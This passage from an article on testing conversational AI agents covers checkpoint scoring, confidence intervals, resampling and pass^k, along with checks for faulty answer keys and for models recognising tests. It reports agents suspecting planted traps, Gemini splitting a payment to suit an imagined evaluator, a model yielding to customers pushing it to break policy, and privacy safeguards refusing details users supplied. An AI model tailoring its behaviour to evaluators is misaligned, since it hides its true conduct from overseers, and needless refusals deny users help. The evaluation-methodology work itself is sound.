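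A total can even conflict with the results it summarises. Coval ran its version of the restaurant test nine times, with five points per run, and reported that Gemini scored 43 out of 45. According to the same report, Gemini failed to recognise the wrong order in seven of the nine runs. Each of those failures should have lost Gemini a point, leaving at most 38. If the test had stopped at the first failure, as GoodAI's does, the maximum would have been 31.

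Coval doesn't explain the discrepancy. The judge may have awarded the point for something other than noticing the mistake, or one of the figures may be wrong. Until that is settled, the 43 points aren't evidence that Gemini handled the meal well. A table of passes at each checkpoint would have made the discrepancy obvious before publication.

In Coval's interview test, GPT and Gemini both earned 65 of 81 points when communicating in text. Gemini consistently asked the first required follow-up question but missed the second in 89% of cases, while GPT asked both in 44% of runs. Equal totals again came from different behaviour, although the restaurant discrepancy is a reason to treat these figures with caution.

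For each agent, a builder should publish the number of full passes and, for every checkpoint, how many runs reached it and how many passed. The results file should contain each verdict, why each run ended and where any repair occurred. Others can then apply their own weights without paying to rerun the test.

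## Repeating runs and checking what the score means

A checkpoint table describes only the runs the builder made, and another set of runs might give different results. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues usually ran each scenario three times per setting, which they admit is "not very reliable". All their runs took 142 hours and cost about $7,200, or roughly $80 for each of the 90 combinations of agent and setting. Much of that money went to long conversations. The restaurant test takes only a few short exchanges, so a builder can afford to repeat it far more often.

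### What three runs can tell

Suppose an agent passes all three runs. If its true pass rate is p, the chance of this is p³. The exact 95% interval leaves out any rate that would make the result less than 2.5% likely:

p³ = 0.025, so p = 0.29

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 100%. With two passes out of three, the interval is 9% to 99%.

A builder who only wants to know whether the rate is high enough can use a one-sided lower bound with a 5% chance of error.

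| Passes in a row | Lower end of the exact 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 37% |
| 10 | 69% | 74% |
| 29 | 88% | 90% |
| 59 | 94% | 95% |

A builder needs 29 straight passes to show with one-sided 95% confidence that an agent's pass rate is above 90%. An agent with a pass rate of exactly 90% would pass 28 runs in a row 5.2% of the time (0.9²⁸) and 29 in a row 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹). If the agent fails once, the builder needs 46 runs in total.

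A score can also look more certain than it is when all three runs of a scenario give the same result. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues estimated the spread of their totals by drawing one result at random from each scenario, adding them up and repeating this 1,000 times. If an agent scored 0.6 in all three restaurant runs, every draw from that scenario is 0.6, so it adds nothing to the spread. Llama 3 70B has a standard deviation of 0.0 at four memory spans, but another run could still have gone differently.

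Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the likeliest next token, doesn't remove the need for repeats. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran six coding agents ten times on 500 tasks at each of two temperatures. The gap between an agent's worst and best runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and scores still varied at temperature zero. Testing at zero can also misrepresent how an agent performs in use. One agent averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a builder should test at the temperature the agent will have once deployed.

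### Why fifty checkpoints are not fifty observations

Ten restaurant runs produce up to fifty verdicts, but an agent that misunderstands the opening instruction may fail several checkpoints for that one reason. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) also notes that errors in early turns can spread to later ones. The builder should therefore measure sample size in runs rather than turns.

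Even whole runs can be related. In the mixed version of the LTM Benchmark, the three restaurant meals take place in one conversation, and agents tend to copy their earlier replies. An agent that thanks the waiter for the wrong dish at the first meal may therefore do so at the next two. Variants of one template can also be related, because if the waiter's wording misleads the agent when the dish is salmon, it will still mislead the agent when the dish is trout.

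A formula that *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research shows how much this matters:

effective number of runs = N ÷ (1 + ρ(m − 1))

N is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per script, and ρ measures how similar results from the same script are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With six scripts, ten runs per script and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 runs give about as much information as 11 independent runs.

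#### Resampling whole scripts

The builder can allow for this by resampling scripts instead of single runs:

1. Put all the runs of one script into a group.
2. Draw groups at random until there are as many as at the start. The same group can come up more than once.
3. Calculate the average score of the groups drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

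In an invented example, an agent runs each of six scripts ten times and passes 10, 10, 9, 8, 2 and 0 of the runs, an average of 65%. Treating the 60 runs as independent gives a confidence interval of about 53% to 77%, while resampling whole scripts gives about 32% to 95%. The agent's success depends heavily on the script, and six scripts are too few to predict how it would do on a new one. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the resampling.

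Rupawalla used this method for the bank tasks, keeping each task's eight attempts together. On the 25 tasks without further user messages, GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed 55% of its attempts, with an interval of 39.5% to 70.0%. Treating the 200 attempts as independent would give an interval of about 48% to 62%, less than half as wide.

The correction is sometimes smaller. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on one benchmark and by only 1.10 on another. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, the same correction widened the intervals by 11–27% and left the most common ranking unchanged in all 10,000 resamples.

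Resampling also works poorly with few groups. According to *GYROval*, the usual corrections understate the uncertainty when there are fewer than about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the normal curve, which Miller recommends, for fewer than a few hundred data points. With six scripts, even an interval of 32% to 95% may be too narrow, so the builder should also report each script separately. With only one script, there is nothing to resample, and 29 straight passes support a claim about that script alone.

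#### More scripts or more repeats

Repeating a script reduces the effect of luck on its score, but it can't show how the agent would do on other scripts. Miller considers a case where questions' pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, with 60 runs in total, running 15 scripts four times each gives half the variance of running six scripts ten times each.

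To compare two agents, the builder should run both on the same scripts and calculate the difference between their scores on each script. This removes much of the variation that comes from some scripts being harder for both agents. By Miller's formula, pairing the scores this way halves the variance of the difference if the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

### The average run, the best run and every run

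An average score also doesn't show how reliably an agent repeats its successes. In an invented example, two agents average 50%. Agent G always passes the same half of the scripts and always fails the rest, while agent H passes each script in half of its runs.

| Measure, with five runs per script | Agent G | Agent H |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Scripts passed at least once | 50% | 97% |
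| Scripts passed all five times | 50% | 3% |

G's developer can look for what the failed scripts have in common. H can do everything in the test, but not reliably.

Researchers write pass@k for at least one success in k runs and pass^k for success in all k. If an agent passes c of its m runs on a script, the estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For an agent that passes 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56 ÷ 120, or 47%. Its pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed, so any three must include a success. The builder then averages over scripts.

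One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested passed 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent evidently passed some tasks reliably and almost always failed others.

On Rupawalla's 25 multi-turn bank tasks, Grok 4.7 succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 22 tasks, but on none did it succeed all eight times. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least once on only 14 tasks, but all eight times on five of them. You can't see this difference from their average full-pass rates, which were 36.5% for Grok 4.7 and 42.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

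For an agent that will serve customers, pass^k is usually the more relevant measure, because each customer gets one conversation. The best run matters when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest. A score based on the best run is also sensitive to a lenient judge. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed runs, an agent that always fails still has a 34% chance of at least one pass in eight runs.

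Chong and colleagues extend the best-run measure to partial credit by taking the highest score in k runs. If three restaurant runs score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the best is 0.6 and the average is 0.47. The best score can rise but not fall as runs are added, so agents need the same number of runs for a fair comparison.

An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton University's leaderboard for airline customer service, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the agent with the lowest accuracy (21.3%) has the highest consistency (0.72) because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

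### Rival explanations for a score

More runs make a score more precise, but an agent may fail every run because the test is faulty. Before attributing a score to memory, role adherence or attention to errors, the builder should rule out other explanations.

| Rival explanation | Likely effect on the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses to repeat personal details | Too low | Ask for a neutral detail of the same form |
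| The wording is ambiguous | Too low or too high | Have people take the test, and try several wordings |
| The answer key is wrong | Usually too low | Score runs known to be right, and inspect checkpoints that every agent fails |
| The agent recognises the scene as a test | Often too high | Run the same script with and without signs of a test |
| The agent trained on similar tests | Too high | Use a new private script that people find equally hard |

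#### Refusing to repeat personal details

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues found that commercial models' safeguards often interfered in the longer conversations. When a test asked for personal information, a model might reply that it was only an AI language model, even though the user had already given it the information. They suggest the model may have searched the conversation imperfectly, so a refusal could also hide a memory failure.

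To distinguish a memory failure from a refusal caused by a privacy safeguard, the builder can have the agent play a waiter and vary what the number 4471 refers to. In half the runs, it is the end of a customer's phone number, and in the other half, it is the number on their cloakroom ticket. The customer later asks for the number. If the agent recalls the ticket number but refuses to repeat the phone number, its memory is working. If it can recall neither, the safeguard isn't the main problem.

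The builder should also record refusals separately from wrong answers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had underestimated models' hacking ability because in some runs the model refused the task or stopped working on it.

#### Ambiguous wording

In GoodAI's directions test, the agent must explain how to get from the first place to the last, but the question doesn't specify whether the route must pass through the others. Most agents either failed or repeated the original directions almost word for word. Repeating them requires memory but no understanding of the map, so a pass is weak evidence of spatial reasoning. A builder who wants to test spatial reasoning could ask for the shortest route.

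Even an unambiguous instruction may suit one agent better than another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on five paraphrases of each task. Some models were much more sensitive to wording than others, although most handled technical faults such as timeouts well. If an agent's restaurant score depends on which of five equivalent opening instructions it receives, the builder should report the range of scores.

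#### Errors in the answer key

Faulty tasks can distort a test's scores. The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer, and Princeton University lists 24 of them as having known problems. Some answer keys require a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. In other tasks, the database has the wrong passenger name, or the grading code rejects a correct action.

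Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks and found faults in 25. Nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They learned about the audit that produced the list of 24 only after doing their own. The two audits disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so even careful reviewers can differ about whether a task is fair.

When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the removed tasks must have been about 1.6%. This gap is partly due to how they searched, because they started with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises any score. But they also checked each task by hand and described a specific fault in it, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

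These faults also affect the study by Zhou and colleagues that compared people with simulated customers, because 50 of its 165 tasks came from the airline set. Both groups had the same tasks, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either group's success rate.

A builder can copy the search by looking closely at any checkpoint that almost every agent fails, or that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones. Language models can suggest suspect tasks but shouldn't make the final decision. GPT-5 flagged 35 of the airline tasks, and the human reviewers in the Kirgis audit agreed with only 23. A script should also give full marks to a correct run written by a person. Checking this exposes errors in the answer key and false failures by the judge.

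#### Recognising the scene as a test

The LTM Benchmark opens with the message, "I am going to subject you to a Long-Term Memory benchmark." Many agents still thanked the waiter for the wrong dish, so telling an agent that it is being tested doesn't guarantee that it will look for mistakes.

Newer models can often recognise a test without such an announcement. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

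Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Most of the records were short questions or coding sessions, so the scores may not apply to roleplays.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that the ability to detect a test and the tendency to act differently in one can differ considerably. Measuring only detection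 therefore can't show that a score is inflated.

Agents may suspect that an error was planted. While Rupawalla was developing the bank tasks, an agent called one email "likely planted" and wondered whether it was a trap. In another run, Gemini split a payment in two because it thought an evaluator would want to see two deposits. Rupawalla then removed the conspicuous clues. In one task, agents speculated about an evaluator in both successful and failed runs, so such remarks don't prove that suspicion helped.

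The builder can run the restaurant script with and without telling the agent that it is a test. If the agent catches more wrong dishes when told, that score overstates how alert it would be when not told. If there is no difference, the agent may have recognised both versions as tests. A useful third version keeps the events but makes the job realistic. The agent orders dinner for a user through a delivery service, and the confirmation lists the wrong dish.

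Afterwards, the builder can show the model the test transcripts in a fresh conversation, mixed with real ones, and ask which are tests. The real transcripts should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that who wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

#### Training on similar tests

Castillo-Bolado and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark could lose its value once developers start aiming for a high score. The comparison with a private script described earlier can expose this, but only if people pass both scripts about equally often. Otherwise, an agent may do worse on the bicycle-shop interview simply because the interview is harder.

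Rupawalla withholds the bank tasks, graders and full records to keep models from training on them, so other researchers can repeat the experiment only if he gives them access. A test builder can publish one set of scripts as examples and keep a second set private for scoring.

### People taking the same test

In a human baseline, people take the agent's place. They get the same opening instruction and the same messages from the waiter, and the same judge scores their replies. The studies with people described earlier mostly had them play the customer, to test whether simulated customers were realistic.

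The results for each checkpoint are more useful than the total. If four of ten people order a drink and a meal together, the first checkpoint is penalising normal behaviour. If several accept the wrong dish, the builder should ask them after the meal why they did. Some may not have noticed, while others may have thought playing along was part of the task. An agent's silence could then have either explanation.

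If ten people all pass, the calculation used for agents gives a lower bound of only 69% on the human pass rate. A small group is therefore better for finding faults in a script than for estimating that rate precisely.

A human baseline is harder to collect for long conversations, because reading 120,000 tokens would take a person about six hours. The builder may have to limit the baseline to the restaurant scenario on its own and a short mixed version. If the agent has an external memory, people should be allowed to take notes. Otherwise, the agent has an advantage that has little to do with how well it follows a conversation.

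### Whether scores predict behaviour with real users

A fair and repeatable test can still miss differences that matter in use. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 of the sound airline tasks in which the customer pressed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for passing all five runs, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. The two are therefore not equally suited to a company whose customers often argue about refunds.

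The customers in that study were simulated too, so although it shows that a score can miss an important weakness, it doesn't show how often either model would give in to real people. Zhou and colleagues found that agents' success rates can change when people replace simulated customers, as did Seshadri and colleagues.

Comparing test results with records of real conversations is the direct way to check what the score means. For the restaurant test, the builder could find cases where a customer misstated an earlier order and count how often each agent noticed. Ranking the agents by how often they noticed should give roughly the same order as the wrong-dish checkpoint. With only four agents, two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in 24, so an exact match is encouraging but far from conclusive.
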